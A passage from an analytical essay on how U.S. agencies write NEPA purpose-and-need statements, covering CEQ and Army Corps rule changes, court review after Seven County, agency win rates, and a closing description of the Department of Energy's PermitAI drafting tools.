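The more basic objection is that governments are entitled to pursue a goal simply because they want it. Voters elect councils and legislatures partly to decide whether a city should have a railway or a cargo hub, and NEPA does not require them to choose a different goal. Silberman made a version of this point when he said that the act puts no substantive limit on an agency's objectives. On this view, a judge or philosopher who rejects a goal as a mere desire overrules the people whose job was to choose it.

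That is a good reply to anyone who would forbid an agency to pursue a want, but it helps less when elected bodies want different things. When Alexandria's city council settled its lawsuit in early 1999, it announced that it still preferred ten lanes but thought funding decisions were more likely than litigation to shrink the project (City of Alexandria 1999). Under the compromise, the builders would make room for twelve lanes but mark only ten at first, according to the *Archive of Prominent Section 106 Cases* (1999), a record of disputes over historic sites. At Thunder Basin, the state of Wyoming had asked for more poisoning and shooting in 2013, while Congress had told federal agencies to help endangered species recover. The Forest Service could not defer to both, and by writing one side's preferred method into the need, it took that side before it had compared the alternatives.

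Even a single, undisputed preference does not have to decide which alternatives get studied. Kirsch and Rippy propose letting the need set the range of alternatives and the purpose explain the choice among them. A council could still openly prefer rail, but it would have to see what it would give up by choosing it. Honolulu's council had at least seen rail compared with an elevated road for buses before it voted, which makes its choice easier to respect than one a drafter had already made in the statement of purpose.

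## Who drafts the purpose statement, and the rules that bind the drafter

In a permit case, the applicant usually describes first what the project is for, and its consultant often turns that description into a draft. The lead agency edits the draft, hears from other agencies and the public, and takes legal responsibility for the final wording. Outsiders may read the statement many months after its main choices were made. The rules on how much of the applicant's version an agency should keep have changed repeatedly since 2020.

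### From the application to the final EIS

The Army Corps of Engineers' current permit rules, *Procedures for Implementing NEPA; Processing of Department of the Army Permits* (2025), let an applicant submit its own statement of purpose. The applicant may also write the whole EIS, or have a contractor write it, under the supervision of the district engineer, the Corps official who decides most permits. In that case, the applicant and the district engineer work together on the purpose, the alternatives and the schedule. The district engineer must then evaluate the document independently.

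An outsider who wants a different purpose has a few chances to ask for one:

| Stage | What the Corps does | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the notice of intent | Talks to the applicant; may hold public meetings | Raise the issue at a meeting, if there is one |
| Notice of intent to write an EIS | Must ask for comments on alternatives or effects; may state the purpose | Propose alternatives and object to the purpose |
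| Writing the EIS | Must seek comments from federal agencies with relevant legal powers or expertise; may ask the public | Other agencies can object within their own field |
| Draft EIS | May publish one | Comment on the wording, if there is a draft |
| Final EIS | Must publish it, with responses to substantive comments | Go to court |

The notice of intent is the best of these chances, because the Corps has not yet paid for studies of the alternatives it prefers. But the notice does not have to include the purpose, so people may have to guess it from the project description. They can still get the Corps to reveal it by proposing an alternative. If the Corps rejects a pipeline because it "does not meet the purpose", it must have a purpose in mind that a pipeline would not meet.

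Other agencies have more influence than the public, but the district engineer considers only comments tied directly to an agency's legal powers or special expertise, and keeps the rest out of the official record. The EPA's warning at Gross Dam would presumably still count, since it concerned wetland rules the EPA had written. The engineer might exclude a wildlife agency's doubts about Denver's forecast of water demand.

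The deadline for an EIS is a further obstacle to late objections. The Corps has two years to finish one and must not let its handling of comments make it late. A new purpose can bring in new alternatives, each of which needs its own study, so asking for a new purpose after eighteen months is close to asking the Corps to start again.

The comments in Toledo fit this pattern. The FAA sent its draft EIS to the EPA and to state and local agencies in December 1989, then published it and held a hearing early the next month. Over the following six weeks, Citizens Against Burlington sent twenty-five letters and individuals sent more than three hundred. After the EPA criticised how the FAA had measured noise, the FAA added a second analysis, of how loud a single event would be at twenty-six places. The critics got a better study of the airport's effects, but the final EIS compared only two options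 in depth, the Port Authority's plan and no action.

### The consultant in Toledo

The Port Authority picked the firm that wrote that EIS. Soon after applying to the FAA on February 2, 1989, it hired Coffman Associates to write an environmental assessment and then turn it into an EIS. Coffman wrote the drafts and responded to the FAA's comments.

CEQ's regulations did not allow this. The lead agency had to write an EIS itself or select the contractor that did. The contractor also had to sign a form declaring that it had no "financial or other interest in the outcome of the project", and Coffman had not signed one. CEQ took such an interest to include any known benefit beyond a better professional reputation.

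The FAA argued that it had prepared the EIS itself, that if Coffman was the preparer, the FAA had selected it, and that the missing form had done no harm. The D.C. Circuit rejected all three arguments. The FAA had named Coffman in the EIS under "List of Preparers", and Judge Thomas, after consulting a dictionary, took "prepare" to mean put into written form. The EIS also stated that the Port Authority had chosen Coffman and that the FAA had "concurred". Thomas held that agreeing to the Port Authority's choice did not count as selecting the consultant.

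Thomas still let the EIS stand, because he thought the FAA's failure to look for its own contractor had not compromised the "objectivity and integrity" of the process. He was more troubled by the missing disclosure form. Coffman had also started a noise study for the Port Authority, and the size of that job would depend on what happened to the airport. The FAA had assured the opponents by letter that Coffman had no undisclosed stake that might disqualify it. Thomas wrote that this "does not reassure us". He ordered the FAA to get the form signed and, if it revealed a conflict, to decide promptly what to do about it.

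This remedy was weak because the court ruled in June 1991, thirteen months after the FAA had published the final EIS. A form signed then could reveal a conflict, but not how a different firm would have written the EIS. The court also upheld the EIS before anyone knew whether there was a conflict. Nobody showed anything in Toledo as blatant as in Utah, where the Tenth Circuit gave the highway agency less deference because the drafting firm's contract had promised a particular finding by a particular date.

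Thomas deferred to the agency on the goals of its action, but a firm chosen by the applicant had drafted the document under review. The FAA edited the draft actively and may have written the purpose statement itself, since much of it describes the agency's own legal duties. But courts defer on the assumption that the agency did the thinking, and the rule on contractors was one of the few ways to ensure that it had.

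### Applicant goals in CEQ's rules, 1978 to 2022

CEQ's November 1978 regulation covered purpose in one sentence, which required an EIS to specify briefly "the underlying purpose and need to which the agency is responding" in proposing an action and its alternatives. The word "underlying" refers to the problem behind a project. The sentence did not mention applicants, and its reference to "the agency" makes the purpose the government's own.

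CEQ partly filled that gap in 1981 with guidance known as the Forty Questions, which advised that reasonable alternatives are those that are practical or feasible, "rather than simply desirable from the standpoint of the applicant". Whether the applicant liked an option, or could carry it out itself, was not supposed to be decisive.

The 1978 sentence stayed in force for more than forty years but settled little about how narrowly an agency could define a project's purpose. Courts applying it upheld an FAA purpose statement based on Toledo's goals but rejected a BLM statement based on Kaiser's.

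The Council on Environmental Quality's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2020) took effect on September 14 of that year. When an agency had a statutory duty to review an application, the rule required it to base the purpose and need "on the goals of the applicant and the agency's ...". It also redefined reasonable alternatives as those that are feasible, meet the purpose and need, "and, where applicable, meet the goals of the applicant".

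The new definition was arguably the bigger change because it added a criterion that the agency could not remove by writing a broader purpose. At Marion, the Corps could have described the purpose as supplying water to the city and the district, but separate sources would still not have met the definition if Marion's goals included a single lake.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022), published on April 20 and effective on May 20, reversed both changes. It restored the substance of the 1978 sentence and removed the reference to the applicant from the definition of reasonable alternatives. The council called an applicant's goals "an important, but not determinative, factor" in the purpose. Other factors included the agency's mission and legal duties, national policy, local needs and the desired condition of the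 land.

The dispute was partly about what the 2020 text meant. Some commenters read it as allowing an agency to consider only the applicant's goals and the agency's own authority, while others thought it left room for the public interest. CEQ agreed with the second reading but deleted the sentence so that agencies would not misread it.

CEQ had justified the 2020 wording by citing the D.C. Circuit's Toledo decision. In 2022, CEQ correctly said that the court had been applying the 1978 sentence and had never told every agency to put the applicant's goals first.

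Supporters of the 2020 rule said that the older approach had let agencies put their own goals ahead of the applicant's. They also argued that studying options the applicant cannot build wastes everyone's money, and that the no-action alternative keeps the comparison from being too narrow. The argument about waste has some force, especially for a small applicant with one piece of land, but the no-action argument is weaker because comparing a dam with no dam does not show whether a pipeline could supply the same water with less damage.

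CEQ specifically asked how the change would affect the length of reviews. It received 94,534 comments on its proposal, about 93,900 of them form letters, but none offered data or evidence on that question. Some commenters predicted delay and others predicted no difference, and CEQ went ahead based on its own experience.

### What Congress added in 2023

The Fiscal Responsibility Act, signed on June 3, 2023, amended NEPA to require that alternatives be technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", as quoted in a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a legal advocacy group. CEQ's 2020 definition included both conditions and a third, that alternatives meet the applicant's goals, which Congress left out.

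The omission helps anyone who argues that an applicant's goals don't bind the agency, but the words "of the proposal" are open to dispute. Elsewhere, the amended act refers to the underlying purpose and need for the "proposed agency action", which for a dam is the permit. An applicant could argue that "the proposal" means the dam, and that its purpose is therefore whatever the builder says it is. An opponent could answer that Congress used both phrases to mean the same thing. Thomas and Buckley disagreed in much the same way in 1991 over the words "proposed action".

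The amendments also require a lead agency to have procedures that let a project's sponsor, normally the applicant, prepare the environmental assessment or EIS under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. The Port Authority broke the rules when it chose Coffman in 1989, but today it could hire Coffman openly or write the EIS with its own staff.

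There are good reasons to allow this. An applicant knows its project better than anyone else, and an agency short of staff may take years to write what a consultant could write in months. The supervising agency should also catch many factual errors, but it is less likely to notice a missing alternative. A reviewer who reads that a pipeline would cost $40 million can check the figure, but if the draft omits the pipeline, the reviewer has to think of it.

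The page limits and two-year deadline in the same amendments may also encourage narrower purposes. According to a CEQ survey quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, final EISs from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, and only 7% met the 150-page limit that CEQ had recommended since 1978. That limit is now law for all but the most complex projects. A drafter who must cut an EIS to less than a quarter of its usual length could shorten the analysis of every alternative, but it is quicker to write a purpose that fewer alternatives meet.

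### Whether the Corps's "independent judgment" survived

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Implementation Rule*, published on May 1, 2024, revised CEQ's regulations once more. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order by President Carter that CEQ had relied on for its power to make rules, and directed CEQ to rescind its NEPA regulations. CEQ announced their removal on February 25, and it took effect on April 11. The removal also ended the requirement for the disclosure form that Coffman failed to sign, so an agency that wants one now has to require it under its own procedures.

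The rescission left agencies with the statute and the procedures they adopted for themselves. The Corps replaced its permit rules on July 3, 2025. Its old rules, which the Seventh Circuit cited in the Marion case, required the Corps to use independent judgment and to define a project's purpose from both the applicant's and the public's perspective.

The new rules keep the first half of that duty. They base the purpose on "the Corps' statutory authority and independent judgment", and the district engineer must exercise that judgment even if the applicant supplies its own statement. But the section on purpose no longer mentions the public's perspective, and it adds that the purpose "must be informed by the goals of the applicant". A district engineer can still decide that the public needs water and not a lake, but an opponent can no longer cite a sentence that requires the Corps to consider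 the purpose from the public's perspective.

"Informed by" is weaker than the 2020 instruction to base the purpose on the applicant's goals, because an official can consider a goal and then depart from it. But it gives those goals more weight than the Interior Department's handbook did in the Eagle Mountain case, where they were only background. The Army Corps of Engineers (2025) rescinded its separate NEPA rules for projects it builds itself and replaced them with procedures that cover the whole Defense Department.

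The provision in the Corps's permit rules with the most control over purpose may be a different one, on the "scope of analysis", which determines how much of a project the EIS covers. If the EIS covers only the part that needs a permit, it states the purpose of that part alone. The Corps gives the example of a power station that needs a permit for a water pipe. The purpose is to provide more electricity to a named area if the EIS covers the whole station, but "to obtain cooling water from the river" for the station if it covers only the pipe.

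Other power stations, and perhaps wind farms, would meet the purpose of providing electricity, but almost nothing except a pipe would meet the purpose of obtaining water from the river. Because the Corps's model sentence includes the river as the source, it rules out groundwater and air cooling, much as a road agency might rule out other crossings by naming 11400 South in its purpose statement.

The same choice can depend on geography. A fifty-mile power cable that crosses one river needs a permit for the crossing, and the EIS covers only that crossing. If thirty of the fifty miles run through wetlands and other waters under the Corps's control, the EIS should cover the whole line. The cable does the same job in both cases, but only the second EIS gives the public a comparison of ways to deliver the power.

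The Corps can fairly defend its narrow scope because it regulates work in water, has no authority over most of what happens on dry land, and has used nearly the same test since 1988. It would be odd for an official who controls one pipe to redesign a region's power supply. But the district engineer alone decides the scope, so an objector who disputes only the wording of the purpose may need to dispute the scope instead.

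The new rules are only partly narrow. An EIS should still discuss other locations and "project substitutes", meaning different ways of doing the job. The discussion of the no-action alternative normally covers options that the applicant cannot carry out, and FERC put the undersea cable there in the Vancouver Island case. But a reasonable alternative must now be legally feasible as well as technically and economically feasible, and the statute does not require legal feasibility.

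Both sets of rules will apply for some time. Applications submitted before July 3, 2025, stay under the old rules. If the Corps had not yet given public notice of an earlier application, it may use the new rules, but only if the applicant agrees, whether or not opponents do.

### FERC's draft policy and the new permitting act

In October 2026, FERC proposed to stop asking applicants for air dispersion modelling, which estimates how pollution spreads from a source, in its NEPA reviews of natural gas projects. Commissioners approved the draft policy by four votes to one, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Proposes Dropping Air Modeling for Compressor Stations, LNG* (2026). Comments were due by November 16, according to *Submit Comment to FERC on Air Dispersion Policy*, a form circulated by opponents. FERC's announcement concerns air quality and mentions no change to purpose statements,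 so the proposal would affect how FERC measures one kind of harm, not which alternatives it compares.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act could matter much more. Senate leaders unveiled the bill on September 30, 2026 (Law360, *Senate Leaders Unveil Project Permitting Overhaul*). The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, with 14 Democrats in favour and two Republicans against (Political Wire, *Senate Passes Measure to Speed Up Energy Projects*, 2026). Congress sent it to the President on the night of December 1 (White House, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*, 2026), and he signed it two days later.

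The legal scholars complained to senators that the bill let developers define the question. CEQ gave applicants that kind of control in 2020 and withdrew it in 2022. If the enacted provision works as the scholars described, a future CEQ could not undo it in the same way, because an agency cannot repeal a statute.

If the final act kept the original bill's 180-day period for agencies to revise their procedures, and that period starts with the President's signature, the deadline is June 1, 2027. The Corps would then have to decide, for the second time in two years, whether "independent judgment" can stay in its rules.

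## How courts review purpose statements and how often challenges succeed

The rules on wording a purpose matter only if someone, usually a judge, can enforce them. NEPA itself doesn't give anyone the right to sue, so opponents of a project sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Agencies win most of these cases, and even when challengers win, much of the project may have gone ahead anyway.

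### What the judge looks at

The judge reads the documents the agency collected while making its decision, without holding a trial, and the challenger has to show from them that the agency acted unreasonably. The judge disregards arguments the agency's lawyers think of later, and may also disregard objections that nobody raised during the comment period. In 2025 an appeals court refused for this reason to consider extra ship traffic at a Texas oil terminal, according to Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, an annual review for the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP).

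When the dispute is about alternatives, the court works through up to four questions:

1. Was the stated purpose reasonable?
2. Given that purpose, did the agency consider a reasonable range of alternatives and explain why it rejected the others?
3. If the agency made a mistake, did it matter?
4. If it did matter, should the court cancel the approval or leave it in place while the agency corrects the mistake?

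Under the D.C. Circuit's test from the Toledo case, an agency's purpose must be neither too narrow nor too broad. If a court accepts the purpose, it also accepts every criterion in it, and this usually decides whether the agency could reject an alternative. The challenger can then win only by showing that the alternative does meet the purpose or that the agency gave a poor reason for rejecting it.

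Once a court upholds an agency's purpose statement, the agency may need to compare very few alternatives. In an Oregon case, the Forest Service compared only two plans for an experimental forest-thinning project, and they were virtually identical. The Ninth Circuit upheld the purpose statement and, on that basis, the two alternatives, according to Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Analysis of Narrow Range of Alternatives in EIS*.

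### The burned trees of California

Fires in 2020 and 2021 burned millions of acres of national forest in California and left dead and dying trees beside roads, trails and buildings. The Forest Service decided to cut down the dangerous ones in nine national forests, up to 300 feet away on each side of the road. It chose that distance because a falling tree might knock over others closer to the road. It wrote three environmental assessments, one for each region, instead of an EIS. Seven environmental groups sued in July 2023, according to Western Livestock Journal's *9th Circuit upholds decision in USFS post-wildfire project*.

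The trial court's ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Klamath Forest Alliance v. United States Forest Service* (2024), lists five purposes:

- to reduce safety hazards beside roads, trails and facilities
- to keep those roads, trails and facilities intact and usable
- to reduce the fuel that the damaged trees would add to another fire
- to work economically and efficiently
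- to provide for the trees' recreational and ecological value, if this did not substantially undermine the first three purposes

The Forest Service also adopted an "overinclusive" policy, preferring to cut too many trees rather than too few because nobody can predict exactly which ones will hit a road.

The agency studied only its proposed project and the no-action alternative in detail. It briefly considered treating a smaller area, cutting less heavily, and closing some roads, trails or facilities, but rejected all three because they would leave hazardous trees standing near roads. Closing a road would seem to meet the first purpose, because it would protect people from falling trees, but it would fail the second, because it would not keep the road usable.

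The trial judge, Rita Lin, ruled for the Forest Service, and the groups appealed. On October 17, 2025, three Ninth Circuit judges affirmed her ruling in a six-page decision, *American Whitewater v. United States Forest Service*. The groups had admitted that the statement of purpose was not unreasonably narrow, but they objected to the policy of putting safety first. The judges found that policy reasonable "even if it ultimately narrowed the range of alternatives", and they upheld the range itself in one paragraph.

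The groups probably lost their best argument because of the admission. The five general purposes look broad, but the policy of cutting too many trees made the safety purpose a standard that no lighter version of the project could meet. The Forest Service's own project did not fully meet that standard either. The agency had left out wilderness and roadless areas after hearing from the public, and near roads it planned to fell only trees with a moderate or high hazard rating.

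The groups had suggested also leaving out some rough roads that did not lead to recreation sites or private land. Lin answered that the public may still drive on those roads and that emergency crews may need them. That is a sensible reason to prefer the larger project, but a weaker one for refusing to compare it with the smaller one, since the agency had already accepted some risk elsewhere. Neither court discussed that inconsistency.

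The groups did prove one mistake. The Forest Service had defended its conclusions about protected rivers with a specialist's report that the public had not seen during the comment period. The appeals court held the mistake was harmless. The agency had known about the effects, which involved less than fourteen miles of protected river, and the groups' own lawyer said the report reached the same bare conclusion as the published assessment.

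### What *Seven County* decided

The panel also declined to address the Supreme Court's new standard for NEPA cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Forest Service Plan to Remove Burnt Trees Upheld on Appeal* (2025). The Court set that standard on May 29 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board wrote an EIS of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, mainly because the board had not fully studied the effects of more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, though three justices agreed only with the result and did not join Justice Kavanaugh's opinion.

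The Court held that the D.C. Circuit had not deferred enough to the board, and that NEPA did not require the board to study the effects of separate projects. Kavanaugh also wrote that deciding which alternatives exist and whether they are feasible takes predictive and scientific judgment, and that courts must be at their "most deferential" when they review it. He said courts should not "micromanage" agency choices that fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness". He added that a flawed EIS does not always justify cancelling an approval, at least when there is no reason to think a better one might have led the agency to refuse the project.

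In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court did not rule on how narrow a purpose may be, because the dispute was about effects. Lower courts have started to infer what the case implies for purpose statements. In the Willow oil case, the Ninth Circuit held that the BLM's method of choosing alternatives was within the broad zone of reasonableness, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coal. v. Eagle Cnty., Colo*. That method used a full field development standard, which excluded options much as a purpose does. The Tenth Circuit also applied the more deferential approach in its Gross Dam reversal, where it accepted a purpose made up of several related needs.

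According to *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a summary from the conservative legal group the Federalist Society, the opinion means that an agency's choice of alternatives is a factual question that courts should not second-guess. Columbia Law School's climate law blog was less definite about what had changed, saying that the Court had perhaps clarified the standards, modified them, or announced new ones.

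There is a good argument against extending the decision to purpose statements. Kavanaugh wrote that judges decide the meaning of the statute for themselves but defer to agencies on questions of fact. Engineers can predict better than judges whether a two-lane bridge could carry Mill Road's traffic. But what Congress meant by "the purpose and need of the proposal" is a question of law, and a judge can tell as well as an engineer whether an option fits the words of a purpose statement.

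But Kavanaugh also told courts to respect "policy-laden choices" about the breadth of an agency's inquiry, and few choices affect that breadth more than the choice of purpose. Courts had given agencies wide discretion over purpose long before 2025, so the broader reading will probably prevail in many cases without much argument.

### How often agencies win

Danko and colleagues found 32 appeals court decisions on substantive NEPA questions in 2025. They excluded one from their statistics because the majority did not rule on NEPA. Of the other 31, agencies won 22 outright, lost three and got a split result in six. That gives agencies a success rate of 71%, or 81% if each split counts as half a win.

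They list thirteen decisions issued after *Seven County* but count only twelve. Agencies won eleven of the twelve outright (92%), and the other, Willow, counts as a split result.

The table compares these figures with those from three earlier reports in the same series: Swartz's *Recent NEPA Cases (2005)*, the *NEPA Cases Law Update 2020 Annual Report* and Hudson's *NEPA Case Law (2022)*. It also includes a 2006 Humboldt State University study, *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law*, which looked only at disputes over alternatives.

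| Decisions | Source | Number | Agencies won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals about alternatives, 1996–2005 | *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law* | 37 | 30 (81%) |
| Federal courts, 2005 | Swartz | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Appeals, 2020 | *NEPA Cases Law Update 2020 Annual Report* | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Appeals, 2022 | Hudson | 27 | 21 (78%) |
| Appeals, 2025 | Danko and colleagues | 31 | 22 (71%) |
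| Appeals after *Seven County*, 2025 | Danko and colleagues | 12 | 11 (92%) |
| Appeals about alternatives, 2025 | Danko and colleagues | 9 | 8 (89%) |

By subtraction, agencies won only eleven of the nineteen decisions issued in 2025 before *Seven County*. They won eleven of the twelve issued afterward, but twelve cases are too few to establish a trend. If agencies still won 79% of the time, as in 2020, they would win at least eleven of twelve cases by chance about one time in four. One of the eleven later wins was also just a preliminary ruling, which let a detention center in the Everglades keep operating during an appeal.

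There seems to be no reliable count of how often challenges to a purpose statement succeed. The Humboldt study comes closest, but its figure of 30 wins in 37 covers all complaints about alternatives. It found that a badly constructed purpose was the second most common of these complaints, after an incomplete range of alternatives.

Opponents criticized the agency's framing of the purpose in at least two of the nine disputes over alternatives in 2025, and the agency won on alternatives in both. One was the burned-trees case, and the other concerned a forest restoration project in Washington state. In the Washington case, the Forest Service had rejected eleven alternatives without detailed study, including one the opponents called "natural succession". The court held that the opponents had not described natural succession in enough detail for the agency to study. In a third case, opponents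 wanted non-gas alternatives to a gas pipeline, and the court accepted FERC's answer that these would not transport gas to the applicant. Opponents did defeat a purpose statement in *Western Watersheds Project v. Vilsack*, but that case came seven months before *Seven County*.

All these figures depend on which cases a study includes. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, analyzed 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. The NAEP reviewers counted 234 decisions for the same years, presumably because they included only those that settled a substantive NEPA question. Agencies won about 80% of the 387 appeals, according to *NEPA Case Pile-Up Shows Need for Reform*, a summary by NAM, the manufacturers' trade association. The two methods therefore give similar success rates.

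These appeals figures also leave out the many NEPA cases that end in trial court, where most begin. For example, they miss cases in which an agency loses at trial and decides to redo its EIS. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, a post on an environmental law blog, called this omission a fatal flaw in the institute's study. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, covered more than 1,400 cases and included trial courts. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) judged the follow-up better and more open about its limits, but said its conclusions ignored them.

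Even a perfect count of court outcomes would not show what share of purpose statements are too narrow, because opponents choose which projects to fight and agency lawyers can fix weak statements before anyone sues. An 80% win rate for agencies could mean that they mostly write reasonable statements or that courts mostly accept unreasonable ones.

### Losing with an acceptable purpose

An agency can also lose a case even if the court doesn't strike down its purpose statement. *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided on February 27, 2026, concerned a plan to drill 5,000 oil and gas wells over ten years in a project area of about 1.5 million acres in Converse County, Wyoming.

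The BLM compared the companies' plan with no action and with a modified plan that had the same number of wells on fewer sites. Others had asked it to consider slower drilling, with an annual limit on new wells. The BLM refused, partly because it considered a slower pace inconsistent with its objectives.

Judge Tanya Chutkan checked that claim against the BLM's statement of purpose. Under that statement, the agency had to respond to the proposal while letting the companies exercise their lease rights. But it would also decide whether to approve, modify or reject the project, and would "minimize or avoid environmental impacts" as far as possible. The BLM had admitted that fewer wells a year might mean less air pollution. Chutkan concluded that slower drilling fitted the stated purpose, which the agency had by then stopped disputing.

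The BLM's other reasons failed too:

- **It had no authority to slow drilling on existing leases.** Chutkan held that federal law lets the government control the timing and pace of development.
- **It could not impose a limit on about a third of the area.** She did not see why a limit on the other two-thirds was therefore speculative.
- **The modified plan already reduced the effects.** She found that it kept the same pace of drilling and would produce almost the same air pollution.

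The BLM's lawyers gave a better version of the second reason. They argued that federal land in the area is mixed with state and private land, whose owners could drill faster and cancel out any slowdown. This might well be true, but the BLM had not included it in the EIS, so Chutkan could not consider it.

She also found that the BLM had treated greenhouse gases as all-or-nothing. It had rejected carbon-neutral drilling as infeasible, explaining that companies cannot safely stop burning off or releasing gas completely. It had not considered the partial measures people proposed, such as better leak detection and more efficient compressors.

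The BLM promised to minimize harm without ranking that promise against its other aims, and it might have won with a worse statement of purpose. The Forest Service had also listed ecological value among its aims for the burned trees, but it ranked that aim below safety and access, so opponents could not use it to bring back a lighter option. A cautious drafter who compared the two cases would weaken or delete the BLM's promise, making the next EIS's purpose narrower and easier to defend.

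Chutkan's ruling may not survive an appeal. The Petroleum Association of Wyoming (2026), whose members include drilling companies, objected that she had ignored *Seven County*, which her opinion never mentions. But she faulted the BLM mainly for giving reasons that contradicted its own documents or the law, and even a very deferential court requires a reasonable explanation.

### What a successful challenge achieves

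Chutkan cancelled both the EIS and the approval. Courts decide whether to do this by weighing the seriousness of the mistake against the disruption cancellation would cause. She thought the BLM might decide differently after studying slower drilling, and she considered the cost of delay a normal result of complying with NEPA.

But the companies kept their existing permits and wells. The opponents had sued in September 2022 and asked in March 2023 for an order stopping the project during the case. Chutkan refused, partly because she thought they were unlikely to win. She also ruled that they lacked standing to challenge the individual permits. In September 2024 she found a serious mistake in the BLM's groundwater model and temporarily stopped approvals that relied on the EIS. The BLM then did separate, smaller reviews and approved 255 more permits between August and October 2025. She ruled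 that the opponents would need a new lawsuit to challenge those.

Madison (2026) reported in *Huge Wyoming 5,000-Well Oil Project Loses In Court, But Drilling Continues* that the BLM was still issuing permits in the area after the ruling, under an older land-use plan. Maria Katherman, a board member of one of the groups that sued, had noticed little difference on the ground. Steve Degenfelder, an oil company executive, said development was now going permit by permit, and so more slowly. The opponents may have got something like the pace they wanted, but the BLM still has not compared that pace with the companies' plan, and no single EIS covers the whole area.

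Appeals courts have also been reluctant to cancel approvals. Danko and colleagues describe three appeals in 2025 in which the deciding issue was the remedy, and in all three the court left the agency's action in place. In one, about gas projects in Texas, the judges did not want to disrupt the projects over mistakes they considered fixable. In another, a judge pointed out that immediate cancellation would leave the successful challengers with less protection than they had before they sued.

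Delay harms both developers and challengers. The Utah railway got its approval in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. The median infrastructure project in the Breakthrough Institute's second study spent a year and seven months in legal proceedings. A sound project may lose its financing if a court stops work during that time, but if work continues, the builder may finish before the case ends, as Denver Water did at Gross Dam.

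Most purpose statements never reach a judge. People file just over 100 NEPA lawsuits a year, according to research by Bennon and Wilson quoted in The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), a post on a forest policy blog. Lawsuits are much more common against large projects. In the sample used in Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, opponents challenged in court a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed an EIS. But a lawsuit needs an opponent with money, a lawyer and a stake in the outcome, and somebody has to notice that an option is missing. A court is therefore far more likely to review a narrow purpose statement for an unpopular dam near a city than the same wording for a pipeline few people have heard of.

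### Whether courts should defer on purpose

The best reason for deference is that NEPA leaves the choice of goals to the agency, as Silberman argued in the Potomac bridge case. Another reason is that judges are inconsistent. Adelman and Glicksman studied fifteen years of NEPA cases and found that how strictly judges reviewed agencies depended partly on the judges' political affiliation, especially when the law's environmental aims conflicted with the politics of the president in office. A more deferential rule should leave less room for judges' politics to influence their review.

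Strict review also affects projects that never reach a court. Bennon and Wilson found that judges defer much less when an agency has left out an alternative entirely, so agencies study almost everything to try to protect the EIS from lawsuits. Kavanaugh blamed the fear of being sued for longer documents, higher costs and projects that nobody starts, including solar and wind farms.

Critics doubt that courts were ever as strict as Justice Kavanaugh implied. In the paper *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Glicksman (2025) mocked the idea that sweeping deference had suddenly become a "bedrock principle". Agencies were already winning nearly four in five appeals in 2020 and 2022, and they have won all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court has heard. These win rates do not fully answer Kavanaugh, because an agency that wins most of its cases may still write a 3,600-page environmental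 review for fear of losing the next one.

Courts protect an agency more by deferring to its statement of purpose than by deferring to its technical findings, because the purpose usually determines which alternatives the agency has to consider. Expertise is also a weaker reason to defer about purpose. The Corps's expertise is a reason to trust it on how much water a pipeline can carry, but not on whether Marion and its neighbor had to share a source. A court could let the agency choose the goal and still ask for a reason, written before the decision, for each criterion that excluded a proposed option.

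The Forest Service would probably have passed that test on most points, because it had explained why it preferred to cut too many trees. The Corps would have failed it at Marion. In Wyoming, the BLM would have had to put its point about neighboring landowners in the EIS, where opponents could have checked whether those owners planned to drill faster.

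## AI systems that draft environmental reviews and frame problems

Courts defer to an agency's statement of purpose because they assume its officials thought about it. Staff at several agencies can now use AI tools to find old reviews, sort public comments and write first drafts, so officials may start their thinking from an AI draft. The most detailed test of AI drafting measured how well AI systems write a section that an expert has already specified, so it provides little evidence of how they would define a project's purpose themselves.

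### The PermitAI tools

The Department of Energy funds PermitAI, a project at its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The laboratory lists eight tools, most of them open only to federal staff, who are still testing them. It does not mention purpose-and-need statements in any of its descriptions, so the third column below is an inference from what each tool does.

| Tool | What it does | Possible effect on the purpose statement | Who checks the result |
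|---|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA | Finds past reviews and answers questions about them | Supplies old statements to copy | The user, against linked sources |
| CommentNEPA | Sorts and summarizes public comments | Can highlight or bury an objection | The user, who can re-sort comments |
| WriteNEPA | Drafts parts of EISs and environmental assessments | Might draft the statement itself | A subject expert |
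| PermitLex | Finds and summarizes court rulings | Can warn of wording that lost in court | A professional reviewer |
| PermitReg | Checks legal citations | Corrects citations only | The tool is itself a check |
| PermitCE | Helps staff show that a project needs no EIS or assessment | Little, but drafts project descriptions | The user preparing the evaluation |
| EngageNEPA | Finds and summarizes public notices and meetings | Helps outsiders' objections arrive in time, if it opens to them | The user, against the original notice |
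| NEPA-MCP | Gives AI agents federal data about a site | Little | The user, against official records |

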